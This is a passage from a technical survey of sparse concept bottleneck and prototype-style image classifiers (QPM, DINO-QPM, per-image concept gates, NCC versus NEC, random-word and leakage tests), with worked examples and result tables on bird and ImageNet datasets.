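QPM then trains the network again with the assignment fixed, for 40 epochs (passes through the training images). The features adapt to frozen weights, whereas GLM-SAGA fits the weights to frozen scores. With 200 bird species, five features per species and 50 features in total, each feature is used for 20 species on average. Fine-tuning pushes a feature towards something those species share, since a feature that detected only one of them would do little to identify the other 19.

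The table compares models built on a ResNet-50. Norrenbrock and colleagues cropped the CUB photographs to the bird. The SLDD-Model, from the same group's earlier paper *Take 5* (2023), selects features and fits their weights with GLM-SAGA, then fine-tunes the features to the sparse layer.

| Model | CUB accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | Features per class | Features overall, CUB | Features overall, ImageNet |
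|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 86.6% | 76.1% | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| GLM-SAGA, features frozen | 78.0% | 58.0% | 5 on average | 809 | 1,627 |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5% | 72.7% | 5 on average | 50 | 50 |
| QPM | 85.1% | 74.2% | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| QPM with ten per class | 85.7% | 74.5% | 10 | 50 | 50 |

QPM scores 1.5 points lower than the dense model on CUB and 1.9 lower on ImageNet. It beats GLM-SAGA on frozen features by 7 points on CUB and 16 on ImageNet. The SLDD-Model, which also fine-tunes its features but finds its weights with GLM-SAGA, closes about nine tenths of that gap, so QPM's discrete optimisation adds only 0.6 points on CUB and 1.5 on ImageNet. The optimisation helps more when fewer features are allowed, adding 1.5 points on CUB with 20 features overall.

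Giving every class exactly five features also seems to help accuracy. When Norrenbrock and colleagues required five only on average, accuracy on CUB fell from 85.1% to 84.3%, though the difference was not significant on a dataset of car models. Using the same number of features for every class also makes a class offset unnecessary, so two classes differ only in which features they have.

The bonus term lets the builder steer the selection. In TravelingBirds, a variant of CUB, all training photographs of a species have the same kind of background, while the test photographs have random backgrounds. The dense network reached 33.8% accuracy, evidently because it relied on backgrounds. QPM reached 64.7%, which rose to 68.9% when the bonus favoured features that respond near the centre of the picture.

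### QPM on a frozen backbone

Fine-tuning a whole network takes a lot of computation, and a large pretrained backbone often serves several tasks, so its owner may not want to change it. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) leaves its backbone, DINOv2, unchanged. DINOv2 was trained on images without labels. It divides a picture into small patches and outputs a vector for each patch, plus one summary vector for the whole picture.

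DINO-QPM discards the summary vector that classifiers normally use, because nobody can trace its contents back to a place in the image. A small four-layer network, the adapter, turns each patch vector into 512 feature values, and averaging over the patches gives one value per feature for the image. The optimisation then picks 50 of the 512 features and assigns five to each class, as before. Fine-tuning changes only the adapter, and an epoch takes 6 seconds instead of 40. An L1 penalty, this time on the feature values at each patch, discourages responses scattered over the background.

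On uncropped CUB photographs, DINO-QPM reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the ResNet-50 QPM and 87.9% for a plain linear classifier on DINOv2's summary vector. On the car dataset, it reached 94.0%, compared with 91.7% for the linear classifier. A version with 40 features and four per class was just as accurate.

This comparison doesn't establish that sparsity leaves accuracy unchanged, because the adapter is a non-linear network and the comparison classifier is linear. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that DINOv2's developers reported higher accuracy for their linear classifier, which could use more of the backbone's outputs. Surprisingly, the adapter reached only 78.1% on CUB with a dense last layer, ten points less than with the sparse one. But the dense version had no L1 penalty on its feature values, and raising that penalty during fine-tuning increased accuracy considerably,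 so the assignment alone can't explain the difference.

The method's accuracy also depends on the backbone. On CUB, it fell to 86.5% with a larger DINOv2 and to 37.1% with the original DINO, whose patch vectors seem to contain too little information about the image as a whole. DINO-QPM also confused several photographs of the least flycatcher with similar species, although the dense model recognised them. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute these errors to DINO-QPM no longer using background cues.

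### Signed weights and yes-or-no assignments

QPM classes are easy to describe and compare. Shiny Cowbird and Bronzed Cowbird, for example, share four of their five features and differ only in the fifth. Real-valued weights are harder to read, because two classes can use the same concepts in different proportions. In the SLDD-Model for ImageNet, 14 pairs of classes had weight vectors more than 99% similar. But real-valued weights can make a crest count twice as much as a conical bill, which QPM cannot do.

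Signs cause more trouble than sizes. Both the weight and the concept score can be negative, so there are four cases:

| Weight | Concept score | Effect on the class score | In the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Raises it | A red breast counts for cardinal |
| Positive | Negative | Lowers it | A missing crest counts against cardinal |
| Negative | Positive | Lowers it | A crest counts against tanager |
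| Negative | Negative | Raises it | A missing crest counts for tanager |

In the last case, the model uses a feature the bird lacks as evidence for a class. This can sensibly separate two similar species, but it is often uninformative. One of Label-free CBM's main reasons for a bird was "NOT a brown and white color scheme", which is true of many species. Srivastava and colleagues found that such reasons made up 23.1% of the top five concepts across CUB test images for Label-free CBM and 0.56% for VLG-CBM.

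In explanations of single images, "NOT" marks a negative concept score, but in De Santis and colleagues' diagrams of whole classes, it marks a negative weight. Zero is the average score, so a concept with a negative score may still be in the image.

QPM has no negative weights, so the absence of a feature can never raise a class score. It can lower the score, because QPM standardises its features before fine-tuning and their values can fall below zero. Excluding negative weights reduces accuracy only slightly on the datasets in the table above. On ImageNet, QPM reached 74.2%, compared with 74.3% for Q-SENN, a related model that allows negative weights. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction could matter more on other datasets. If every bird in a dataset except one had a black beak, the shortest description of the exception would be "no black beak", but QPM might have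 to assign the black-beak feature to all the others instead.

The larger difference is that a CBM's concepts have names before the last layer is trained, while QPM's features have none. Strictly speaking, QPM is therefore not a CBM until somebody names its features, which is harder than it seems. Among photographs of the two cowbird species, the value of the feature that separates them rises sharply when the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye is visible. This relationship mostly disappears over the whole dataset, because the feature also responds to other things in less similar birds. Naming the feature "red eye" would therefore help explain how the model distinguishes the two cowbirds, but would be misleading in an explanation of the whole model.

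### Correlated concepts and equally accurate models

When concepts carry nearly the same information, a sparse layer's choice between them can be arbitrary. Suppose "red breast" and "red belly" always have the same score. Weights of 2 and 0 then give the same predictions and the same L1 term as weights of 1 and 1. Only the L2 term differs, and it is smaller for the even split, which is why Wong and colleagues say that the elastic net tends to bring in correlated features together. At α = 0.99 the difference is tiny, with a penalty per unit of λ of 2.00 for the uneven split and 1.99 for the even one. If the two scores differ even slightly, chance differences in the training images can decide which concept gets the weight. A user who reads that the model uses the breast and not the belly would then be treating a chance result as meaningful.

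The same problem exists for whole models. The Rashomon set is all models that perform almost as well as a good reference model. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define it for CBMs as every model whose combined class and concept error is at most ε higher than the reference model's. They set ε to 0.03, which allows class and concept accuracy to each fall by about 1.5 percentage points.

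Feng and colleagues look for varied members of this set by training ten CBMs at once on a shared frozen backbone, each with its own small set of trainable additions. The loss keeps the worst of the ten accurate and penalises similarity between their concept scores. They then list each model's ten most important concepts and count the different concepts across the lists, which would be 10 if all the models agreed.

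| Dataset | Ten CBMs trained to differ | CBMs differing only in their random start |
|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (animals) | 59 | 43 |
| CUB | 63 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61 | 36 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 57 | 36 |

The last column is more worrying for anyone who trains a single CBM, because those models' lists of important concepts had limited overlap even though the models were not trained to differ.

For the class "beaver", one model's top five concepts included "fly", "stripes" and "desert", while another's included "chewteeth" and "small". Feng and colleagues sort such concepts into kinds of evidence by the signs of their weights and scores. They define "excluding evidence" as the absence of a concept that supports a class, but they apply the label to concepts with positive weights and negative scores, which count against the class by the arithmetic above. The concept lists are therefore safer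 to rely on than these labels.

The experiment's label predictors are ordinary linear layers with no sparsity penalty, so it does not directly count equally accurate sparse models. Sparsity probably would not remove the problem, though, because a sparse layer has to drop most of the near-duplicates, while a dense layer can spread its weight over all of them.

If a model gives "jungle" a large role in recognising deer, having several good models lets its builder switch to one that doesn't, without retraining. Similarly accurate models can also differ in fairness. Across ten of them on CelebA, a dataset of faces, the gap between two groups in how often the model correctly detected an attribute ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. Combining several models also helped distinguish two similar birds, with 81% accuracy on the Blue Grosbeak compared with 73% for models that differed only in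 their random start. But having a choice also lets someone pick the model with the most presentable explanation. Feng and colleagues suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance or reporting the whole set of models alongside the chosen one.

### Few concepts per class, many overall

In the comparison on CUB, GLM-SAGA used only five features per class but 809 of the 2,048 features overall. On ImageNet, it used 1,627 overall. The per-class limit would therefore save little work for someone who wanted to check every feature.

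The bird classes also share few features. With five features for each of 200 species, the model has 1,000 non-zero weights, so each of its 809 features is used for 1.2 species on average. Such a feature may simply detect its species, in which case the explanation amounts to "it is a cardinal because it looks like a cardinal". Norrenbrock and colleagues found an extreme case in a newer version of ResNet-50, where GLM-SAGA reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet with 1.1 features per class. The features had largely done the classification already, though the model would seem excellent if judged by NEC alone.

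QPM avoids this by capping the total number of features below the number of classes, but many classes then have to share each feature. With 50 features for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each feature is used by 100 classes on average, and 100 classes probably don't often share a single property that a person could name. A builder who reports NEC should therefore also report how many concepts have a non-zero weight for at least one class, and how many classes use a typical concept.

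## Limiting how many concepts are used for each image

A limit on concepts per class has to suit every image of the class, which is hard for a class as varied as ImageNet's pineapples, where some images show peeled fruit and others show pineapples in a field. If the class has five concepts in total, each kind of image gets only two or three. If the class had ten and the model used only the five relevant to each image, each explanation would still contain five concepts.

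The limit is tightest in a two-class model with a single output score. De Santis and colleagues point out that five non-zero weights in such a model mean five concepts for the whole dataset. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) studied one such two-class task, distinguishing real photographs from AI-generated pictures. The scores of their CLIP-based detectors were associated with many overlapping cues, such as how clean or polished a picture looks, so five concepts would probably be too few. They therefore also tested a model that selects concepts separately for each picture.

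Sparse weights do little to reduce the number of concepts that affect an image's class scores. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) counted a concept as active if its score was non-zero and at least one class gave it a non-zero weight. On ImageNet, an average of 4,238 of Label-free CBM's 4,521 concepts were active per image. For VLG-CBM, the average was 3,019 of 4,300, although it had only about five non-zero weights per class. A concept's score is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every concept that any class uses changes some class score.

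### Gates predicted from the image

Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, put a gate z in front of every concept. The gate is 1 if the concept is on for this image and 0 if it is off, and the score for a class becomes

Σ (gate × concept score × weight), summed over all concepts.

The model learns a matrix V that predicts the gates for each image, because gates learned separately for each training image would not cover new images. Multiplying V by CLIP's embedding of the image gives one number φ per concept, and a high φ means that the concept's gate should be open.

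Gradient descent does not work with a strict on-off gate, because a tiny change in φ usually leaves the gate unchanged. Panousis and Marcos compare three softer substitutes, each of which adds a penalty to the classification loss for open gates.

The L1 version sets each gate to z = σ(φ), where σ(φ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−φ)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty, λ times the sum of the gates, shrinks them, but none reaches exactly zero.

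The L0 version penalises the number of open gates. A count changes in jumps, so this version makes the gates random and penalises the expected count instead. The gates follow the Hard Concrete distribution. In each training step, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each gate and computes

v = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + φ) / β)

v′ = v(ζ − γ) + γ

z = min(1, max(0, v′)).

With β = 0.1, most values of v are close to 0 or 1. The second line stretches the range to between γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With these settings, a gate with φ = 0 is exactly 0 in 44% of draws, exactly 1 in 44%, and in between in 12%. A gate is nonzero with probability σ(φ − β log(−γ/ζ)), which here is σ(φ + 0.24). The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities. After training, σ(φ) replaces the random v.

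The third version treats each gate as a coin flip, or Bernoulli variable, that comes up "on" with probability π = σ(φ). It compares π with a fixed prior probability p = 0.0001, which expresses the expectation that almost every concept is off. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two,

π log(π/p) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − p)).

A gate with π = p incurs no penalty, and one that is certain to be open incurs a penalty of log(10,000), or about 9.2. Training therefore opens a gate only where the concept reduces the classification loss by more than the penalty. Fitting probabilities while penalising their distance from a prior in this way is called variational inference. During training, a smoothed coin flip similar to the first line of the Hard Concrete recipe replaces the strict one.

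The table applies the formulas to three concepts with invented values of φ. It lists the penalties before multiplying them by any scaling factor, and the L1 penalty equals the L1 gate.

| Concept | φ | L1 gate, or Bernoulli probability | Hard Concrete gate after training | L0 penalty | Bernoulli penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 7.7 |
| Conical bill | −1 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.9 |
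| Black wings | −4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

### The threshold and the second round of training

Most of these gates are still fractions, so the builder picks a threshold θ. (Panousis and Marcos call it τ, a letter De Santis and colleagues use for something else below.) Gates above θ become 1 and the rest become 0. At θ = 0.1, all three versions keep red breast and conical bill, and at θ = 0.5 they keep only red breast.

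Panousis and Marcos first train V and the class weights together for 1,500 epochs. They then freeze V, apply the threshold and retrain the class weights for 200 epochs, because the old weights were fitted to soft or random gates. They repeat the thresholding and retraining for a range of thresholds and keep the threshold with the best Clarity, a score that combines accuracy, sparsity and the correctness of the concepts. In one set of models for CUB, an average of about 6 of the 312 concepts stayed on per image with L1, 14 with Bernoulli gates and 51 with L0.

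Percentages can make such results look sparser than they are. One of the 2023 models switched on 8.5% of its 4,505 concepts for the average ImageNet picture, or about 380 concepts. The 2023 paper also defines "sparsity" as the share of concepts that are on, while the 2026 paper defines it as the share that are off.

If the threshold is too high, some images have no open gates at all. Every class then gets a score of zero, or just its offset if the model has one, so all such images get the same prediction and an empty explanation. Panousis and Marcos count the concept precision of these images as 0, since leaving them out would overstate the model's precision.

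Some images can be left without any concepts, and the average number of concepts per image doesn't show how many. When Panousis and Marcos applied a threshold of 0.9 directly to the concept scores of an ordinary CBM, an average of 2.5 concepts per bird image remained and accuracy was 15.4%. At a threshold of 0.5, 20 concepts remained and accuracy was 61.7%. With an average as low as 2.5, some images probably had no concepts, so the share of such images is worth reporting too.

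### The same number for every image

A simpler rule keeps the k concepts with the highest scores and switches off the rest. It has no gates to train, and it never leaves an image without concepts. With k = 2, the invented bird model keeps red breast and crest. Cardinal then scores 6.25 and tanager 1.5, so the prediction is still "cardinal". But the rule discards evidence from absent concepts, such as the low score for black wings that had counted against tanager. It also ignores how well a concept distinguishes the classes, and it gives a plain bird as many concepts as a colourful one.

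Panousis and Marcos tested the rule on CUB with two sources of concept scores.

| Concept scores | Top 16 | Top 64 | Bernoulli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on CUB's attribute labels | 47.8% | 70.8% | 77.5%, with about 11 concepts on |
| CLIP's similarity to the attribute names | 34.2% | 50.6% | 76.4%, with about 14 concepts on |

Stammer and colleagues' method, AnyBottle, lets k, the number of concepts used for an image, be chosen after training. It puts the concepts in one order for the whole model and trains the final predictor with nested dropout, which removes all the concepts after a varying point in that order. The predictor can then work with the first five concepts or the first fifty. Images can use different numbers of concepts, but the concepts are always added in the same order.

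### Gates that reveal the class

Learned gates may outperform the top-k rule partly because of leakage. Each gate depends on the whole image embedding, not just on its concept's score, so information about the class can reach the label predictor through the gates as well as through the scores.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied this problem for methods that train a feature selector together with a classifier. They proved that if the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a sparsity penalty selects at most one feature per input. The selector does the classification itself and encodes the class in its choice of feature. In one experiment, such a system recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel.

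CUB has 200 species and 312 attributes, so the gates could encode the species in the same way. V could open the gate for "hooked bill" on every cardinal and on no other bird, whatever their bills look like. The model would then be accurate, but its short explanations would be false.

The evidence that this happens in CBMs is indirect. In the 2023 experiments, adding gates raised accuracy on CUB from 64.7% to 72.3% with one version of CLIP and from 75.1% to 79.5% with another, although the classifier received far fewer concept scores. Removing inputs can improve accuracy by reducing overfitting, but this is unlikely to explain the 42-point gap between the top-16 rule and Bernoulli gates in the CLIP row of the table. CLIP's scores barely detect CUB's attributes, with an ROC-AUC of 56.5%. Much of the information about the species therefore probably comes from which concepts are selected.

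Retraining the class weights does not solve the problem, because the new weights can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues instead train a separate classifier on random selections that keep each feature with 50% probability. Random selections contain no information about the class, so this classifier can't learn a code. Builders of CBMs could likewise train a label predictor with random gates and then test it with the learned gates. If this predictor is much less accurate than the retrained one, the learned gates probably encode the class.

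Gates can also hide part of the reasoning. Jethani and colleagues proved that jointly trained selectors tend to leave out features whose only role is to determine which other features matter. In their example, a blood test for heart injury determines which scan is relevant to a patient's risk, but the explanation would show only the scan. In a bird model, water in the background might open the gate for "webbed feet", and the explanation would include only the feet.

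### Selecting from the concept scores alone

In the selective CBM of Schrodi and colleagues, whether a concept stays on depends only on the concept scores and a learned offset for each concept. The gates receive no other information from the image.

The model finds its own concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each image's backbone features as a weighted sum of shared concept vectors, with no negative weights. A concept's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the image's features. Some concepts generally score higher than others, so a common cutoff would favour them. The offset o corrects for this.

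Schrodi and colleagues tried three selectors. For a score of 0.30 and an offset of 0.25, they work as follows.

| Selector | Rule | Output | How it limits the number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Subtract o and replace negative results with 0 | 0.05 | Elastic-net penalty on the outputs |
| JumpReLU | Keep the full score if it exceeds o, otherwise output 0 | 0.30 | Penalty on the number of active concepts |
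| TopK | Subtract o, keep the k largest results and replace negative ones with 0 | 0.05 if among the k largest | The choice of k |

A sparse linear layer then predicts the class from the selected scores, so the model limits how many concepts it uses for each image and each class. Early versions relied too heavily on a single concept, so the researchers added dropout, which randomly switches off some of the selected concepts during training.

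| TopK selector | Concepts available | Average active per image | Share active | Accuracy | Accuracy without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 42 | 1.4% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| CUB | 200 | 64 | 32.1% | 75.0% | 75.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 1,825 | 162 | 8.9% | 51.2% | 52.4% |

The often-quoted figure of 1.4% of concepts used per image is for ImageNet, which has many concepts to choose from. On CUB, the model still used about a third of its concepts for each bird. Selecting concepts did not reduce accuracy much on any of the three datasets.

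Concept scores can still leak information about the class, but using only a small number k of concepts for each image limits how much. When Schrodi and colleagues replaced the discovered concepts with random ones, accuracy fell quickly as k decreased, while it stayed high with the discovered concepts. However, the discovered concepts have no names. GPT-4o often described them poorly, so the researchers edited or rewrote its descriptions where necessary. They also looked at the top images for 100 of the concepts and judged that 12 mixed several meanings.

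Schrodi and colleagues also combined their discovered concepts with the earlier Bernoulli gates. The gates left on 66.5% of the concepts for ImageNet and all of them for CUB, far more than in the experiments of Panousis and colleagues. The two studies used different concepts, so their results don't contradict each other. But they show that adding gates does not guarantee sparsity, and that the number of concepts left on needs to be checked for each new model.

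### Sparse regression for each image

A model can also choose concepts by solving a small regression problem for each image, without training a selector. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) look for the shortest list of concepts whose text vectors have a weighted sum close to CLIP's vector for the image. They draw the concepts from the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, after some filtering. They recommend about 10 to 30 concepts per image.

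In such a regression, each concept's weight depends on which other concepts are included. If "red breast" already accounts for the redness in CLIP's vector, adding "red belly" improves the match very little, even though each phrase would have a high similarity score on its own. SpLiCE also excludes negative weights, because it is unclear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean.

CLIP's image and text vectors lie in somewhat different regions of their shared space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image vector from the image's vector and the average concept vector from each concept's vector. Otherwise, adding concept vectors with positive weights could not approximate the image's vector well.

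*Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) selects a few concepts for each image from a bank of millions. It first retrieves the concepts most similar to the image, then runs a sparse regression on this shortlist. PCBM-ReD, the method of Gong and colleagues, also decomposes an image's vector into a small number of concepts. It discards the part of the vector that these concepts can't reproduce, so the classifier never receives it.

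The regression in these methods does not use class labels, so it can't learn a code for the classes as jointly trained gates can. It also can't favour the concepts that matter for a task. For a bird photograph, SpLiCE might select concepts for the branch and the sky but omit the wing bar that distinguishes two species.

### Counting the concepts behind a prediction

The number of contributing concepts (NCC), De Santis and colleagues' alternative to NEC, counts how many concepts it takes to account for most of a class score. The absolute contribution u of a concept is its contribution without the sign. For image i and class r, one sorts these contributions from largest to smallest and finds

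n(i, r) = the smallest n for which u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₙ₎ ≥ ρ · (sum of all u).

Here ρ is the coverage level, a number from 0 to 1 (the other quantity called τ). NCC is the average of n over all N images and C classes:

NCC = (1 / (N · C)) · Σ n(i, r).

For the photograph in the invented bird model, the calculation is as follows.

| | Cardinal | Tanager |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute contributions, sorted | 4.0, 2.25, 0.5 | 3.0, 1.5, 1.0 |
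| Total | 6.75 | 5.5 |
| Needed for 90% | 6.075 | 4.95 |
| Sum of the two largest | 6.25 | 4.5 |
| Concepts needed for 90% | 2 | 3 |
| Needed for 95% | 6.41 | 5.225 |
| Concepts needed for 95% | 3 | 3 |

With this single image, NCC is (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 at 90% coverage and 3 at 95%.

At full coverage, NCC equals NEC as long as no concept score is exactly zero. A contribution is then zero only if the weight is zero. Reaching 100% of the total therefore requires every concept with a non-zero weight and no others, so n is the number of non-zero weights for the class, whatever the image. Averaging this number over the classes gives NEC. De Santis and colleagues consider it safe to assume this condition for their model, because standardised scores are practically never exactly zero. But gates do produce exact zeros, so if only red breast and crest are on in the invented model, NCC at full coverage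 is 2, while NEC is still 3.

To reach a target NCC or NEC, a builder varies the penalty on the last layer's weights. De Santis and colleagues compared versions of M-CBM that had an NCC of 5, at 95% coverage, with versions that had an NEC of 5.

| M-CBM | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts used by at least one class, NEC = 5 | 253 | 29 | 2,343 |
| Concepts used by at least one class, NCC = 5 | 271 | 47 | 2,572 |
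| Accuracy, NEC = 5 | 72.5% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy, NCC = 5 | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

Replacing NEC with NCC made the most difference on ISIC2018, which has only seven classes and so can use at most 35 concepts at an NEC of 5. On ImageNet, the source of the pineapple example, accuracy rose by only one point. The switch should produce some gain in any case, because an NCC of 5 at 95% coverage is a looser limit than an NEC of 5.

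Schrodi and colleagues had earlier used a similar count, but only for the predicted class. At 95% coverage, their TopK selector reduced it from 8.8 to 5.0 concepts on ImageNet and from 46.1 to 24.7 on Places365, but only from 5.8 to 5.3 on CUB. On CUB, the sparse weights had already made explanations of the predicted species short, so the selector mainly removed concepts that affected other classes. These counts are averages, and they varied widely between classes. Goldfish and piggy banks typically needed one concept, while classes such as golden retrievers and monasteries needed far more.

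### What the cutoff hides

A model with an NCC of 5 at 95% coverage may still use hundreds of other concepts, which share the remaining 5% and affect the prediction. De Santis and colleagues therefore end their explanations with a line for the sum of all other concepts. For a photograph of a bridegroom, the five concepts listed for M-CBM add up to 9.48 and the 2,643 others to 0.26, so the five account for nearly all of the total. In the VLG-CBM variant's explanation of the great grey shrike, the 530 unlisted concepts add up to 0.85, more than the fourth (0.77) or fifth (0.60) concept on the list.

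A small sum of unlisted contributions can be misleading because positive and negative contributions can cancel out. For example, contributions of +3 and −3 add up to 0. Adding up their absolute values avoids this.

The concepts left out of an explanation matter most when two classes have similar scores. In the invented model, 5% of cardinal's total absolute contribution is 0.34. If another class scored within 0.34 of cardinal, the omitted concepts could decide the prediction, so the explanation needs to list more concepts when scores are this close.

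## Checking accuracy and meaning at a fixed number of concepts

CBMs usually become more accurate when they can use more concepts, so a fair comparison gives each CBM the same number. Even then, accuracy doesn't show whether a score named "crest" measures crests. On the CUB bird dataset, some CBMs are just as accurate when random words replace their concepts, so separate tests are needed to check whether the scores measure what their names describe.

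### Accuracy at the same NCC

De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with three earlier methods at an NCC of 5, with 95% coverage. They repeated the comparison at NCCs of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 and averaged the six accuracies. The black box in the table is the original classifier. Every CBM listed except DN-CBM uses the same backbone as this classifier.

| Model | CUB, NCC 5 | CUB, average | ISIC2018, NCC 5 | ISIC2018, average | ImageNet, NCC 5 | ImageNet, average |
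|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM (larger CLIP version) | 48.1% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 56.1% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% | 61.4% | 67.6% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| VLG-CBM variant | 69.1% | 72.3% | 64.6% | 72.6% | too costly | too costly |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| M-CBM with an open model | 71.4% | 74.0% | 67.3% | 74.3% | 56.8% | 68.8% |
| Black box | 76.7% | | 79.4% | | 76.2% | |

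At an NCC of 5, M-CBM was less accurate than the black box by 3 points on CUB and 4 points on ImageNet. Label-free CBM was less accurate than the black box by 19 points on CUB and 14 points on ImageNet. The VLG-CBM variant has no ImageNet result because the annotation would have taken about 300 days on one GPU.

The comparison depends heavily on the level of sparsity. On CUB, M-CBM's lead over Label-free CBM is 15.6 points at an NCC of 5, but only 3.1 points when averaged over the six levels. Someone who compared the two methods at 25 or 30 concepts per decision could conclude they were almost equally good.

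M-CBM's lead also depends on GPT-4.1. When the open model InternVL3.5 named the concepts and labelled the images instead, M-CBM scored 5.4 points below Label-free CBM on ImageNet at an NCC of 5. On ISIC2018, part of the lead comes from unequal class sizes. When De Santis and colleagues weighted the seven classes equally, M-CBM's lead over Label-free CBM at an NCC of 5 fell from 11.3 points to 5.9.

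### Replacing the concepts with random words

Srivastava and colleagues proved in 2024 that a dense last layer can recover the backbone's accuracy from random concepts if there are enough of them. If each concept score is a random weighted sum of the backbone's n features, then n scores give n equations in n unknowns. A linear layer can solve these equations for the features and apply the ordinary classifier to them.

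Take a backbone with two features, a₁ and a₂, and two meaningless concepts with the scores

pizza = a₁ + 2a₂

harbour = 3a₁ + a₂.

Suppose the black box recognises cardinals by a₁ alone. Since a₁ = 0.4 · harbour − 0.2 · pizza, a last layer with weights of 0.4 on harbour and −0.2 on pizza gives the cardinal class the same score as the black box. The explanation for cardinal would then be the presence of harbours and the absence of pizza.

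De Santis and colleagues cite studies in which random words matched the accuracy of real concepts once the number of concepts reached about half the number of features. M-CBM uses 278 concepts for CUB, which is more than half of its backbone's 512 features, so a dense last layer could probably reach the same accuracy with random words.

Sparsity weakens this effect because undoing the mixture usually takes many concepts. In the small example, a class limited to one concept could use pizza or harbour but could not isolate a₁. With 512 features, a class limited to five random concepts has only five arbitrary sums to use. But a concept score that really measures crests can by itself help to identify a crested bird.

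De Santis and colleagues tested this on CUB. They replaced every concept name with a random dictionary word of three to eight letters, preceded by "bird", as in "bird pizza". Then they annotated the images for these phrases and trained the models as usual. The prefix made the annotating model more likely to find a phrase in at least some images.

The original VLG-CBM reached nearly the accuracy of the black box at an NCC of about 1.5, both with random words and with real concepts. The cause was its class-conditioned annotation. If "bird pizza" belongs to the cardinal's list, the detector can mark it as present only in pictures of cardinals. A concept layer trained on these labels learns to recognise cardinals, and because one such concept is enough to identify the class, sparsity can't prevent this kind of leakage.

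In the class-agnostic variant, which looks for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random concepts, though it was slightly higher with real ones at low NCCs. M-CBM with real concepts was clearly more accurate than its random version at NCCs of 3 to 5, but the two were similar from about 10 upwards. The concepts' meaning therefore made little difference at five of the six levels averaged for CUB, so the figure at an NCC of 5 is more informative than the average.

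This test shows whether accuracy depends on the concepts having the right names, which doesn't settle whether the concepts are meaningless. If an annotator consistently marked red birds as "bird cherry", for example, the model would have a useful colour concept with a strange name. Some of the random models' accuracy may come from such accidents. De Santis and colleagues concede, however, that limiting NCC does not eliminate leakage, since models with random words still perform far above chance.

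### Two scores for leakage

Where the true concept labels are known, leakage can be measured directly. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores based on information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y, in bits. The mutual information I(c, y) is the amount by which knowing concept c reduces that uncertainty. Writing ĉ for the model's score and c for the true label, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) of concept i is

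CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y)).

The difference is positive if the score carries more information about the class than the concept's true label does. A negative difference would mean that the model has learned the concept poorly, so the formula sets negative differences to zero.

Interconcept leakage (ICL) applies the same idea to a pair of concepts i and j:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

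The ICL of a pair of concepts is positive if their scores carry more information about each other than their true labels do. Averaging CTL over all concepts and ICL over all pairs gives one value of each for the model.

Suppose half of the birds in a dataset have a red breast and, independently, half have a crest. A class contains every bird with at least one of these features, which is three quarters of the dataset, so H(y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true label for red breast removes 0.31 bits of this uncertainty, or 38%.

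Now suppose the model's score for red breast takes three values:

| Bird | Red-breast score | In the class |
|---|---|---|
| Red breast, with or without a crest | 0.9 | Yes |
| Crest only | 0.3 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.1 | No |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the model recognises red breasts perfectly. But the red-breast score alone determines the class, so it removes 100% of the uncertainty about the class instead of 38%, and its CTL is 0.62. The score also shows whether a bird without a red breast has a crest. If the crest score is exact, the two scores share 0.5 bits of information, although the true labels share none, so ICL is 0.5/√(1.5 × 1), or 0.41.

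Parisini and colleagues found real cases of this kind. On a dataset of pictures of simple 3D shapes, two CBMs predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the experimenters replaced the concept scores with the true labels, one model's class accuracy stayed perfect and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. The second model had learned to rely on information that the labels don't contain. Both CTL and ICL were higher for that model, while the usual accuracy measures did not distinguish the two.

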